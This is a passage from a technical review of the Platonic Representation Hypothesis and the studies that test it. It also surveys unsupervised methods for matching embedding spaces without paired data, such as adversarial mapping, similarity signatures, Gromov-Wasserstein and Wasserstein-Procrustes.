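*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim based on such measures. It argues that neural networks are converging towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when they differ in architecture, training data and modality (the kind of input, such as images or text). The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same events, and larger models get better at recovering the events.

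If different models' representations converge, as Huh and colleagues hypothesize, that helps explain how alignment can work without pairs. They suggest that convergence may underlie the success of unpaired translation between languages. A stronger version of the hypothesis, which researchers have tested on text embeddings, holds that one can learn the map between two models' representations without pairs.

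"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models on a set of photographs of places. The models that did best on a standard group of vision tasks represented the photographs most similarly, while the weaker ones varied more. The paper then compared vision models with language models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The vision models embedded the images, the language models embedded the captions, and agreement was measured using the neighbour score with k = 10. Agreement with the vision models rose roughly linearly with how well a language model predicted text. Language models that agreed more with the vision models also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics.

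The score only reached 0.16, though, meaning that an image and its caption shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbours. This is about 16 times chance but far from the maximum. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the alignment is strong but noisy or simply poor. The choice of measure also mattered. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that Huh and colleagues reported only a "very weak trend" with CKA, even among models of the same modality.

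*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposes three causes of convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks at once than for only a few, so training on more tasks leaves less room for models to differ. Larger models can represent more functions, which makes them more likely to reach the best solution if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, and this tendency may strengthen with size. The paper's experiments don't separate these causes. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, object that all three address why shared structure might be growing, but not why any exists.

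The argument applies only to systems trained to do well at many tasks. Huh and colleagues say that a system for predicting protein structures and one for keeping a car in its lane may have little in common. The argument may or may not apply to a technical model, depending on how broad its training is.

### When every model would learn the same kernel

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence is certain. This world is a sequence of discrete events, and each modality observes every event through a fixed one-to-one function. For example, each event produces exactly one image, and no two events produce the same image.

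A model learns from these observations by contrast. Given two observations, it has to tell whether they occurred close together in time or came from random moments. If training succeeds perfectly, the dot product of the vectors for observations a and b is

f(a) · f(b) = log[ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ] + c

P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together, P(a) and P(b) are their separate probabilities, and c is a constant. The logarithm is the pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things occur together than by chance. If a and b each make up 10% of observations, they would occur together in 1% of pairs by chance. If they occur together in 4%, their PMI is log 4, or about 1.39.

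Because the observation functions are one-to-one, two images occur together exactly as often as the events behind them, and so do the two matching captions. The PMI of the images therefore equals the PMI of the captions. A model trained on the images and a model trained on the captions will learn the same kernel apart from the constant, which centring removes. In this world, CKA would be 1 and every item would have the same neighbours in both models.

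Real data on colour provide some support. Huh and colleagues computed similarities between colours from how often they appear together in images, and compared them with similarities from language models trained only on text. Both sets of similarities roughly reproduced the layout of colours in human perception.

The one-to-one premise is a strong assumption, however. Suppose an image model's data contains three separate events, a dog running, a dog sleeping and a beach, each with a probability of 10%. The running dog occurs with the beach four times as often as chance, and the sleeping dog half as often as chance. If both dogs are captioned "a dog", a text model's data contains one dog event with a probability of 20%, which occurs with the beach 2.25 times as often as chance. The text model has one vector where the image model has two, and no amount of training on these captions would separate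 the two events.

Huh and colleagues acknowledge that their proof strictly holds only for one-to-one observations. They mention the experience of a total solar eclipse, which words may not capture, and the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech", which is hard to show in a picture. They instead propose that models converge only up to a limit set by the information the modalities share and by each model's capacity. In a first test, longer and more detailed captions did increase agreement between language and vision models.

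### Testing the one-to-one premise

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, relaxed the premise using one dataset with 11 generated captions for each real image and another with 12 generated images for each text prompt. As they gradually added the extra captions or images, the neighbour score fell, even when they counted any caption of the right image as a match. This drop reflects the score as much as the models. With several images per caption, an image's nearest neighbour is often another image for the same caption, whereas a caption's nearest neighbour must be a caption for different images. When they adjusted the neighbourhoods for these differences in density, the score stayed stable.

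Their test of caption length is more informative. If missing detail were the only obstacle to agreement, long enough captions should remove it. They generated captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into classes such as dog breeds. They measured agreement by representational similarity analysis (RSA), the rank correlation between two models' tables of distances, which depends on the order of all the distances. Agreement between vision and language models rose with caption length, then levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words, well below the agreement between two vision models.

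Within each class, six of the language models ordered the captions almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, but their order differed from that of the vision models. The mismatch therefore wasn't simply due to the language models missing the finer details. Koepke and colleagues conclude that each modality organises fine detail consistently but in its own way.

Agreement between models also depends heavily on the choice of images. In *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion*, Hosseini, Cheung and colleagues (2026) used orthogonal maps to bring the representations of four vision models into a common space, then measured how much those representations differed for each image. Alignment between vision and language models was up to twice as high on images where the representations were similar as on images where they differed. Removing the quarter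 of images with the largest differences raised alignment for every pair of vision and language models they tested.

The researchers haven't identified what the easy images have in common. These images may come closer to the one-to-one ideal because there are fewer ways to interpret them. Whatever the reason, a single score for two models depends partly on the test images, and someone could raise it considerably by selecting easy ones.

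### Comparing against shuffled pairs

Even unrelated models can get a high similarity score. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons why this happens more with larger models.

Width and depth can both raise the similarity score that two models get by chance. Width is the number of dimensions, d, in a model's vectors. When d is large and the number of items, n, is small, even random vectors look somewhat similar, and CKA's chance level grows roughly in proportion to d/n. The neighbour score's chance level depends on n and on the number of neighbours, k, but not on d. Depth matters because researchers often don't know which layers of two models correspond, so they compare every pair of layers and report the highest score. The highest chance score tends to be higher when there are more pairs. A model with 40 layers and one with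 24 give 960 pairs, while two models with 10 layers each give 100.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both by working out what the same procedure would give on mismatched data:

1. Compute the score with the true pairs, including the search over layers.
2. Shuffle the items of one model, so that captions go with the wrong images, and compute the score again. The same shuffle applies to all layers, and the search for the best layers is repeated.
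3. Do this many times, and find the threshold τ that only the top 5% or so of the scores exceed, counting the true one among them.
4. Rescale the true score s to (s − τ) / (1 − τ), or to 0 if it is below the threshold.

For example, calibration turns a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 into 0.125, and leaves a perfect score at 1. Shuffling breaks the correspondence between the two models without changing either model's geometry. In tests on random data, raw CKA rose with width and depth, but the calibrated scores stayed at zero.

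They then repeated the comparison between vision and language on 1,024 Wikipedia pairs, with 204 pairs of models. The correlation between CKA and the capability of the language model was 0.86 before calibration and 0.45 after, and plots of calibrated CKA showed no systematic increase with model size. For Procrustes distance, another measure of global similarity, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85.

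A version of CKA restricted to short distances showed no agreement after calibration either, so the models seemed to share the same neighbours for each item but not the same distances between items. Gröger and colleagues call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic representation hypothesis, since models with the same distances between all items would necessarily have the same neighbours.

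The result for CKA is less secure than the one for neighbours. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, argue that the growth of CKA can disappear because of how the calibration handles the search over layers. The threshold comes from the highest accidental score at any layer, which may not be the layer where the models really agree. It also rises with the number of dimensions a model effectively uses, so the calibration can lower a larger model's score too much. In one family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between CKA and model size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues calibrated CKA at a fixed layer instead, either in the middle or at the end, the trend with language-model size kept its sign. They consider global convergence an open question, which seems right, because calibration has shown that raw CKA scores are poor evidence for convergence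 but hasn't shown that convergence isn't happening.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

The neighbour score has its own weakness because it uses only 1,024 items. A picture's ten nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it, so two models can agree on them for lack of anything closer.

Koepke and colleagues kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as queries but searched for their neighbours in larger collections, or galleries, of a million Wikipedia pairs and then 15 million pairs from the web. They used the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA. The neighbours became closer, with the average cosine similarity between an image and its nearest neighbour rising from 0.80 in the small gallery to 0.91 with a million images.

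Agreement between the models fell sharply as the number of items grew. With k = 10, the neighbour score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million, and with k = 1 it fell from 0.058 to 0.001. A score of 0.008 with k = 10 means that the two models share about one neighbour for every 12 queries. Most of the remaining matches at the larger scales were near-duplicates that the researchers had failed to filter out. In a typical disagreement, the vision model might return another car in the same pose, while the language model returns a caption about the same model of car.

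Chance level also falls as the gallery grows, so 0.008 is still thousands of times better than chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that this is irrelevant, because two identical representations would agree at any scale. Pairs of models from the same modality kept much more of their agreement in the larger galleries, scoring between 0.35 and 0.62. One of these pairs was two sizes of the same language model, which is an easy comparison, but another was DINOv2 and CLIP's vision encoder, which were trained quite differently.

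The agreement score between vision and language stayed stable when k grew with the gallery (k = n/100). In the largest gallery, k was 150,000 neighbours. Stronger language models also kept their advantage at k = n/100 in the gallery of a million items, but lost it at k = 10.

Koepke and colleagues interpret this as agreement about coarse categories and disagreement about the order within them. Results on ImageNet mostly fit this interpretation. Agreement between vision and language reached 83–92% of the agreement between vision models by CKA, which reflects broad differences, but only 51–58% by RSA. Keeping only the three strongest directions of variation in each model raised RSA to 0.75, and adding the rest lowered it to 0.55. However, RSA computed separately within each class reached 77–85% of the vision models' level, higher than for all the images together. The interpretation is therefore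 too simple, because the models also agree on a fair amount of detail within a class.

They also tested whether newer language models continue the original trend. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' alignment worse than guessing their average would have. The trend partly continued on tests closer to ordinary text prediction. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, 2026) finds that the trend persists for newer models as long as the captions are clean and informative, so poor captions may explain some of the levelling off. But it also finds that agreement between vision and language remains well below agreement within one modality, which is evidence against the models having already converged.

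### What "local" means

These results appear to conflict. Gröger and colleagues found that local agreement survives and global agreement mostly doesn't, but Koepke and colleagues found that local agreement collapses while coarse agreement survives.

Gröger and colleagues call a measure local if it depends only on each item's nearest neighbours, so the ten nearest items out of 1,024 qualify. Koepke and colleagues use "local" differently, and care about how similar those neighbours actually are. Ten items are about 1% of the collection, and 1% of a varied collection is still a broad category. Koepke and colleagues think the local agreement that survived calibration and the global agreement that vanished reflect the same coarse overlap.

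Shi and colleagues partly support this by proving that enlarging a gallery at a fixed k shrinks each item's neighbourhood, so scores from small and large galleries compare the models over different distances. The collapse is therefore at least partly an effect of scale. The agreement found with 1,024 items may still be real, but it was agreement about larger differences between items.

For alignment, the relevant scale is the spacing between the items to be matched. Agreement only on coarse neighbourhoods might be enough to match a few hundred very different concepts, but it would help much less with millions of items, where many candidates closely resemble the right counterpart. Readers can't tell which situation applies from a neighbour score reported without k and n.

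### Which items are linked, and how far apart they are

The neighbour score, a local measure, depends only on which items are related, whereas CKA, a global measure, also depends on how strongly they are related. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues try to separate these two factors.

One global measure that ignores distances compares the two models' minimum spanning trees. A minimum spanning tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items. We can build it by adding the shortest links first and skipping any link between items that are already connected. Each tree on n items has n − 1 links, and the score is the share of these that appear in both models' trees.

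This score behaved much like the neighbour score on the same 204 pairs of vision and language models, with a rank correlation of 0.968 between the two. It remained significant for every pair after calibration and generally rose with model size. You et al. conclude that models converge both globally and locally in which items they relate to each other.

They then gave each shared link a weight according to how well the models agreed about its length:

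w = exp(−|log D₁ − log D₂| / τ)

D₁ and D₂ are the link's lengths in the two models after rescaling, and τ (unrelated to the calibration threshold) sets how much disagreement to tolerate. With τ = 0.1, a 10% difference in length reduces a link's weight to about 0.39. At that setting, the neighbour score fell to 39.2% of its original value and the tree score to 34.9%. With τ = 0.01, both fell to less than 6%.

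A stricter test was bound to lower the scores, as You and colleagues acknowledge, but they also found that the advantage of larger models shrank as the test got stricter, both for neighbours and for trees. They found the same pattern between video and text. The models seem to be converging much more on which items belong together than on the exact distances between them.

The evidence that this extends to global structure is weaker. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the models they examined, these links made up about 88% of the links the trees shared. The tree score therefore mostly repeats the neighbour score with k = 1, which would explain the high correlation. The trees also shared more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues couldn't establish that the number of these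 shared links increased with model size.

They also suggest why models might agree on the order of distances but not on the distances themselves. In a simplified theoretical model, two learners with different contrastive objectives learn the same underlying relation but pass it through different increasing functions. With enough data, the learners agree on which distances are larger, but not on how large they are. Some of their results on real networks outside the theory's assumptions contradicted its predictions, so the theory is at best part of the explanation.

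The distinction between order and distance affects the choice of alignment method, because an orthogonal map assumes that distances match across the two models. If only the neighbours match, a method that compares ranks or neighbourhoods may work better.

Research supporting the hypothesis has continued alongside these criticisms. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports evidence that models that predict how a visual scene will change converge, although their architecture limits this convergence. *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) builds on the hypothesis but acknowledges that measured alignment depends on scale, calibration and the choice of items.

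### Whether the shared structure is the structure of reality

Models could share a great deal of structure without that structure representing reality. Ramidi and Scharp accept that embeddings from different languages and modalities have a common structure, but they distinguish this from the claim that the structure represents the world accurately, and from the further claim that it represents the world at its most fundamental level. They reject this last claim, which they take to be the Platonic hypothesis.

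Dragons are one of their examples. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" have similar positions in their embedding spaces, near the words for "serpent" and "monster", and pictures of dragons have similar neighbours. Yet there are no dragons for the words or pictures to represent. Other words, such as "hot" and "cold", describe something real but not fundamental. If you warm one hand and cool the other, then put both in the same lukewarm water, the water feels cold to the warmed hand and hot to the cooled one, which suggests that these words partly describe us.

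Ramidi and Scharp think the common structure comes from human experience. People encounter certain things together, then write about and photograph them together, so text and images have similar patterns. Some of the similarity might also come from the embedding methods, which often normalise their vectors and train on similar objectives.

They may be criticizing a stronger claim than Huh and colleagues intended. Huh and colleagues use "reality" to mean the joint distribution of the events that generate the data, and they allow that an "event" could be just a label linking observations to one another. This is much weaker than a claim about fundamental metaphysics, though the comparison with Plato's cave invites the stronger reading. They also acknowledge that AI researchers often try to imitate human reasoning, which could itself make models more alike.

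Permutation calibration can't show where the shared structure comes from. Shuffling the pairs shows how much agreement would arise by chance, but it removes agreement due to a common human source along with any other agreement beyond chance. The source hardly matters for matching two models trained on human text and images, since "dragon" can be matched to its counterpart either way. It matters more for a model trained only on technical data, which would lack much of the shared structure if that structure comes mainly from everyday human experience.

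## Finding a first match without any known pairs

Two models may share enough structure to determine a match, but we still need a way to find it. A few known pairs make this easy. We can use them to estimate a rough rotation, take the nearest neighbours under that rotation as more pairs, and use those to estimate a better rotation. Repeating these steps, which researchers call refinement or self-learning, can align word vectors from as few as 25 known pairs.

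Without any known pairs, the loop has to start from a guess. In *A robust self-learning method for fully unsupervised cross-lingual mappings of word embeddings*, Artetxe, Labaka and Agirre (2018) tried starting from random guesses, ten times for each of four language pairs. No run translated more than 0.13% of the test words correctly. When they started from a first match computed from the vectors, all 40 runs succeeded, even though that first match was very inaccurate. For English and Italian, it translated only 0.52% of the test words correctly, or about eight of 1,500.

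Such a small number of correct words can be enough because the rotation depends on all the pairs together. Random errors largely cancel out, while correct pairs and near misses, such as *dog* paired with the Italian word for "cat", pull the rotation in roughly the same direction. After the first match, true translations had an average cosine similarity of 0.112, compared with 0.009 for a random map and 0.582 for the best map found with a dictionary. The first match therefore only has to be clearly better than chance, though this is still hard to achieve without known pairs.

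### Adversarial mapping

Conneau, Lample and colleagues (2017), in *Word Translation Without Parallel Data*, were the first to rival supervised word translation without any pairs. Their method looks for a linear map W that makes the whole cloud of mapped source vectors resemble the cloud of target vectors. It doesn't decide which word goes with which until later. A second network, the discriminator, takes a vector and outputs the probability that it is a mapped source vector and not a target vector. The discriminator and the map have opposing losses:

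L_D = −(1/n) Σ log P(source | Wxᵢ) − (1/m) Σ log P(target | yⱼ)

L_W = −(1/n) Σ log P(target | Wxᵢ) − (1/m) Σ log P(source | yⱼ)

Here the xᵢ are the n source vectors and the yⱼ are the m target vectors. L_D falls when the discriminator labels vectors correctly, and L_W falls when it labels them incorrectly. If the discriminator gives a mapped vector a 0.9 probability of being a source vector, that vector contributes a penalty of 0.11 to the discriminator's loss and 2.30 to the map's. The next update to W moves the vector towards a region with more target vectors. The second sum in L_W doesn't contain W, so only the first affects the map. If the two clouds coincide, the discriminator's best output is 0.5 everywhere.

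Training repeats four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of vectors from the 50,000 most frequent words in each language.
2. Adjust the discriminator to lower L_D.
3. Adjust W to lower L_W.
4. Replace W with (1 + β)W − β(WWᵀ)W, where β = 0.01, to keep it close to an orthogonal map. If W stretches some direction by a factor of 1.1, this reduces the factor to about 1.098.

The method assumes that the clouds have nearly the same shape and that only one rotation aligns them. If a cloud looked the same after a half turn, W could be wrong by a half turn and the losses would be just as good. Conneau and colleagues also tried a simpler method that matched only the averages and covariances of the two clouds. Covariances determine a cloud's main axes but not which way each axis points, which leaves 2³⁰⁰ combinations of directions in 300 dimensions. The simpler method failed even when they used a technique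 for choosing the directions. They think this is because it used only global statistics, whereas a discriminator can respond to differences in particular regions.

The best-known result is 83.3% precision at 1 for translation from Spanish to English, compared with 82.9% for a map that used a dictionary of 5,000 words. The test had 1,500 source words and 200,000 possible translations. The adversarial map alone reached 79.7%, and refinement added the rest. For more distant languages, the method scored lower than the dictionary-based map, with 44.0% against 51.7% from English to Russian and 32.5% against 42.7% from English to Chinese.

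These vectors came from Wikipedia, where articles in different languages cover many of the same subjects. From English to Italian, the unsupervised method got 66.2% with Wikipedia vectors and 45.1% with vectors that a different method had learned from web text. The supervised method fell by a similar amount, and Conneau and colleagues attributed most of the drop to the texts. The 83.3% is therefore a result for two related languages under favourable conditions.

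Adversarial training is also unstable. Artetxe and colleagues reran the released code on vectors from less comparable texts, counting any accuracy above 5% as a success. Three of ten runs succeeded for English and Italian, and none did for English and Finnish. For English and German, nine of ten succeeded with the code's default settings, but none did with the settings given in the paper. Someone without known pairs to test against has no direct way to tell which settings are right.

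### Similarity signatures

Artetxe and colleagues avoid this contest by giving each word a signature, a sorted list of its similarities to all the other words. The word *two* should be about as similar to its nearest neighbour as the Italian *due* is to its own, and likewise for the second nearest, the third and so on. This comparison doesn't require knowing which words the neighbours are.

Here are the signatures for the four-item spaces A and B from earlier.

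| Item in A | Signature | Item in B | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.90, 0.50, 0.20 | y | 0.85, 0.45, 0.25 |
| b | 0.90, 0.60, 0.30 | w | 0.85, 0.65, 0.30 |
| c | 0.60, 0.50, 0.10 | z | 0.65, 0.45, 0.10 |
| d | 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 | x | 0.30, 0.25, 0.10 |

The squared distance between the signatures of a and y is 0.0075, while for a and w it is 0.035. Pairing each item with the one whose signature is nearest gives the best matching (a–y, b–w, c–z, d–x) without testing any of the other 23 possible matchings.

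With real word vectors, the method has five steps:

1. Scale every vector to length 1, subtract the average vector, and scale again.
2. Compute the similarity table for each language.
3. Take the matrix square root of each table, which worked better in practice than the table itself.
4. Sort each row and normalise the results as in step 1.
5. Pair words whose signatures are nearest to each other.

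Artetxe and colleagues used the 4,000 most frequent words in each language so the tables would fit in memory. Comparing every signature with every other takes about 64 billion multiplications, which a graphics card can do in seconds.

Sorting makes the signatures comparable but loses information. If six people form a ring of acquaintances, each knows exactly two others, and the same is true if another six form two separate triangles. All twelve people have the same signature, although the two groups have different structures. Signatures also depend on what else is in the vocabulary. If one list of words contained many more animal names than the other, every animal in it would have additional high values near the start of its signature.

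The first match was too weak for the existing refinement loop, which still got stuck. Artetxe and colleagues therefore added randomness to the loop. At first they kept each similarity with a probability of 0.1 and set the rest to zero, so that the dictionary changed from one round to the next. They raised the probability whenever progress stalled. This was necessary for English and Finnish but not for the easier language pairs.

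### Searching for the best overall match

A signature describes one word at a time. A more direct approach is to solve the quadratic assignment problem from the four-item example, which in matrix form is to

minimise ‖K_X P − P K_Y‖² over all permutation matrices P

K_X and K_Y are the similarity tables, and P has a 1 for each matched pair and a 0 everywhere else. The double bars mean that we square every entry of the difference and add up the results.

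How well a matches y depends on which partners b, c and d have, so we can't score each pair separately. If we could, the Hungarian algorithm would find the matching of n items with the best total score in about n³ steps.

The problem is NP-hard, which means that a fast algorithm for every case would also solve a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. An example is the travelling salesman problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. It becomes a matching problem if the items in X are cities, with similarity falling in proportion to distance, and the items in Y are stops on the trip, with a similarity of 1 between consecutive stops and 0 between all others. The best matching of cities to stops then gives the shortest trip. NP-hardness is about the worst case, so two word-vector spaces may be much easier to match, but solvers for thousands of items generally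 can't guarantee the best answer.

Local search doesn't have that guarantee. It starts from some matching, swaps the partners of two items if that lowers the error, and stops when no swap helps. Suppose both spaces contain three animals and three vehicles, with a similarity of 0.9 between any two animals, 0.8 between any two vehicles, and 0.1 between any animal and any vehicle. A matching that pairs every animal with a vehicle has a squared error of 0.06, because six similarities are each off by 0.1. A swap that gives one animal and one vehicle their correct partners raises the error to 4.54, because it separates each from the rest of its group. Local search would therefore stop at the wrong matching, although correcting all six items at once would bring the error to 0. Running the search from many starting points makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

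### Gromov-Wasserstein matching

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Gromov-Wasserstein Alignment of Word Embedding Spaces*, make the problem more manageable by allowing partial matches. They replace the permutation with a coupling Γ, a table in which Γᵢⱼ is how much of source word i's weight goes to target word j. They then minimise

Σ L(Cᵢₖ, C′ⱼₗ) Γᵢⱼ Γₖₗ

The sum runs over all pairs of source words, i and k, and all pairs of target words, j and l. C and C′ are the similarity tables, and L is a penalty for disagreement, such as L(a, b) = ½(a − b)². Each word has a fixed total weight, usually 1/n, and the coupling must assign all of it. With a squared penalty like this, the square root of the minimum is a true distance between the two spaces. If each word's weight goes to a single partner, the sum is the quadratic assignment error, rescaled. For the best matching of the four items, the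 sum is 0.01/16.

The coupling improves in rounds:

1. Start with a coupling, usually one that divides each word's weight evenly among all possible partners.
2. For each possible pair of words, compute how well their similarities to other words agree under the current coupling.
3. Find the cheapest coupling for those costs, with a bonus of λ times the coupling's entropy. Entropy is higher when the weight is more spread out.
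4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the coupling settles.

With an even start, the first round can distinguish words only by their average similarity to all the others, and it favours pairing words with high averages in one space with words with high averages in the other. In the four-item example, the order by average similarity is b, a, c, d in one space and w, y, z, x in the other, and pairing the items in that order already gives the right matching. Later rounds use the individual similarities.

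The entropy bonus makes step 3 fast because it allows the use of the Sinkhorn algorithm, which computes exp(−cost/λ) for every pair, then alternately rescales the rows and columns until they have the right totals. The bonus also blurs the match. When Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised λ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴, precision fell from 81.7% to 78.3% for English to Spanish and from 45.1% to 26.1% for English to Russian. As λ approaches 0, the coupling approaches a one-to-one matching, but the search becomes harder. The objective falls with each round, though the method can still settle on a local minimum.

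With 20,000 words on each side, the full sum has 1.6 × 10¹⁷ terms. A shortcut for squared penalties reduces each round to roughly 1.6 × 10¹³ operations. Memory limited Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola to 20,000 words on a personal computer, so for larger vocabularies they used the coupling to fit an orthogonal map and applied it to the remaining words. An average run took 37 minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with 957 minutes for the adversarial method on the same machine.

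Unlike adversarial mapping, Gromov-Wasserstein matching needs only the two similarity tables. It doesn't assume that a rotation relates the spaces, and they can have different numbers of dimensions. But it assumes that similarities are on comparable scales. With vectors from less comparable texts, its English-to-Spanish precision was only 12.5%. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raised this to 37.6% by rescaling the tables to the same range.

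The choice of solver also matters. In *Unsupervised Alignment of Distributional Word Embeddings*, Diallo and Fürnkranz (2022) match the 20,000 most frequent words using the geometry of the set of possible couplings. Their method outperformed the Gromov-Wasserstein algorithm but took more computation.

### Alternating between matching and rotation

Wasserstein-Procrustes looks for a matching and a rotation at the same time:

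minimise ‖XQ − PY‖² over all orthogonal Q and all permutations P

The rows of X and Y are the word vectors. If we know the matching P, the Procrustes formula gives the best rotation Q directly. If we know Q, finding P is an ordinary assignment problem with a fixed cost for each pair. Simply alternating between the two quickly gets stuck in bad local minima, even on small problems.

Grave, Joulin and Berthet (2018), in *Unsupervised Alignment of Embeddings with Wasserstein Procrustes*, use random batches instead. In each round, they draw a batch of vectors from each language, find the best matching between the two batches under the current rotation, and move the rotation a small step towards the one that fits this matching. They start with 500 vectors per batch and double the batch size twice during training.

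If each language has 20,000 words, two random batches of 500 contain only about 12 translation pairs on average. The matching mostly pairs words from similar regions instead, which is enough to improve the rotation gradually. Larger batches give a better approximation but take longer. With 4,000 rounds, raising the batch size from 100 to 1,600 increased English-to-Spanish precision from 68.5% to 76.3%, and the running time from under two minutes to 22 minutes.

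The result still depends on the initial rotation. Grave and colleagues find one by relaxing the quadratic assignment problem so that P can be any table of non-negative numbers whose rows and columns each add up to 1. The relaxed problem is convex, so any local minimum is also a global one. They solve it for the 2,500 most frequent words and fit the initial rotation to the solution.

The relaxed answer can spread its weight too evenly to use as a matching. For two rings of four acquaintances, a table with 0.25 in every cell has zero error but doesn't show who corresponds to whom. The relaxed answer can still be a useful start when the spaces are less symmetrical. Grave and colleagues tested this by training pairs of English models that differed in some way, so that each word's correct match was known to be itself.

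| Difference between the two models | Accuracy from a random start | Accuracy from the relaxed start |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 70% | 100% |
| Training text | 62% | 100% |
| Size of the context window | 39% | 98.7% |
| Training algorithm | 59% | 98.5% |

When the models used different training algorithms, the relaxed solution alone matched almost no words correctly, but the search that started from it succeeded. These pairs of models were easier to match than models of two different languages, because all of them were trained on English news.

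With refinement, the method got 84.1% from Spanish to English, slightly better than the adversarial method's 83.3%. From English to Russian, it got 43.7%, no better than the adversarial method. *Non-Adversarial Unsupervised Word Translation* (Hoshen and Wolf, 2018) also got 84.1% from Spanish to English by aligning the covariances of the two clouds and then matching repeatedly. Hoshen and Wolf may have succeeded where Conneau and colleagues failed because they refined the first alignment and, according to Grave and colleagues, used hundreds of random starts.

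Diallo and Fürnkranz later extended this approach by representing each word as a region instead of a point. Broader words such as *animal* have larger regions than specific ones such as *Labrador*, and the method matches regions by size as well as position. *Aligning Embeddings and Geometric Random Graphs* (2024) presents informational results and computational approaches for the same problem.

### Which method proved more reliable

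All the methods did well on Wikipedia vectors for related languages, so harder data shows the differences between them better. The table below gives precision at 1 for translation from English, using vectors from less comparable texts. For the adversarial method and signatures, it gives the best of ten runs.

| Method | Italian | German | Finnish | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial mapping | 45.4% | 47.3% | 1.6% | 36.2% |
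| Similarity signatures | 48.5% | 48.5% | 33.5% | 37.6% |
| Gromov-Wasserstein, rescaled | 49.2% | 46.5% | 18.3% | 37.6% |

Picking the best run makes the adversarial method look better than it usually is. Most of its runs for Italian failed, so it averaged 13.6%, compared with 48.1% for the signature method. The signature method was also faster, taking 7 to 13 minutes per run, while the adversarial method took about 45 on the same graphics card.

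Later comparisons mostly favoured VecMap, the software that combines signatures with the noisy refinement loop. *Do We Really Need Fully Unsupervised Cross-Lingual Embeddings?* (Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey that found VecMap by far the most robust unsupervised method, and reports preliminary tests that agreed. But VecMap was not always more reliable in *On the Robustness of Unsupervised and Semi-supervised Cross-lingual Word Embedding Learning* (Doval, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2019), which compared it with MUSE, the software from Conneau and colleagues. From English to Finnish, VecMap scored 19.6% and MUSE 0 with Wikipedia vectors, while VecMap scored 0 and MUSE 17.7% with vectors from web text. With vectors from social media, neither scored above 9% for any language.

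These comparisons test complete systems, so they don't show that signatures are the better first match. Vulić and colleagues attribute VecMap's successes to its refinement and preprocessing, which can make up for a noisy first dictionary. *Revisiting Adversarial Autoencoder for Unsupervised Word Translation with Cycle Consistency* (2019) supports this explanation. It combined an improved adversarial start with Artetxe and colleagues' refinement procedure and got better results on most of the translation tasks it tested.

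Even VecMap failed completely on 87 of the 210 language pairs that Vulić and colleagues tried, many of them distant. The same refinement procedure never failed when it started from 500 known pairs, and it beat the unsupervised version on all 210.

### Choosing a method

The number of items limits which methods are practical. The ranges below are rough because no experiment has compared all of these methods at every size.

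| Number of items on each side | Method to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10 | Test every matching | Several matchings fit almost equally well |
| Tens to hundreds | Quadratic assignment search from many starts | Local minima |
| Thousands, up to about 20,000 | Signatures with noisy refinement, or Gromov-Wasserstein if only similarity tables are available | The first match is no better than chance |
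| More than 20,000 | Match the most frequent items or the centres of clusters, then map the rest | The chosen items differ between the two sides |

For small sets, some solvers, such as the Hahn-Grant solver, also compute a lower bound on the error. If this bound equals the error of the matching the solver has found, no other matching has a lower error.

How much the two sets overlap can matter more than how large they are. A permutation or a standard coupling creates false pairs for items without a counterpart, and these also influence the other pairs. If many items are likely to lack a counterpart, it is safer to start with a subset that both sides probably contain, and to keep only pairs in which each item is the other's nearest neighbour. Adversarial mapping doesn't force individual pairs, but a subject that is common on only one side still changes the shape of that side's point cloud.

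If the similarities are noisy, repeated runs help identify an unstable result, but they should include newly trained embeddings where possible. *When Does Unsupervised Machine Translation Work?* (2020) found that VecMap gave stable results when rerun on the same vectors, but that rerunning the whole training process gave very different ones. Matching results from one set of vectors may therefore show only that the solver is consistent. If even a few hundred trustworthy anchors exist, the results from Vulić and colleagues suggest using them instead of a fully unsupervised start.

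## Refining the match and testing it without an answer key

Refinement depends on a result from 2013, when Mikolov, Le and Sutskever found that a linear map fitted to known word pairs also translated words outside those pairs. With vectors from fairly small collections of text (575 million words of English and 84 million of Spanish), the map ranked the right Spanish word first for 33% of English test words, compared with 13% for comparing spellings and 19% for comparing counts of nearby dictionary words. From English to Czech, where spelling helps less, the figures were 27%, 5% and 9%. Neural network classifiers did no better than the linear map.

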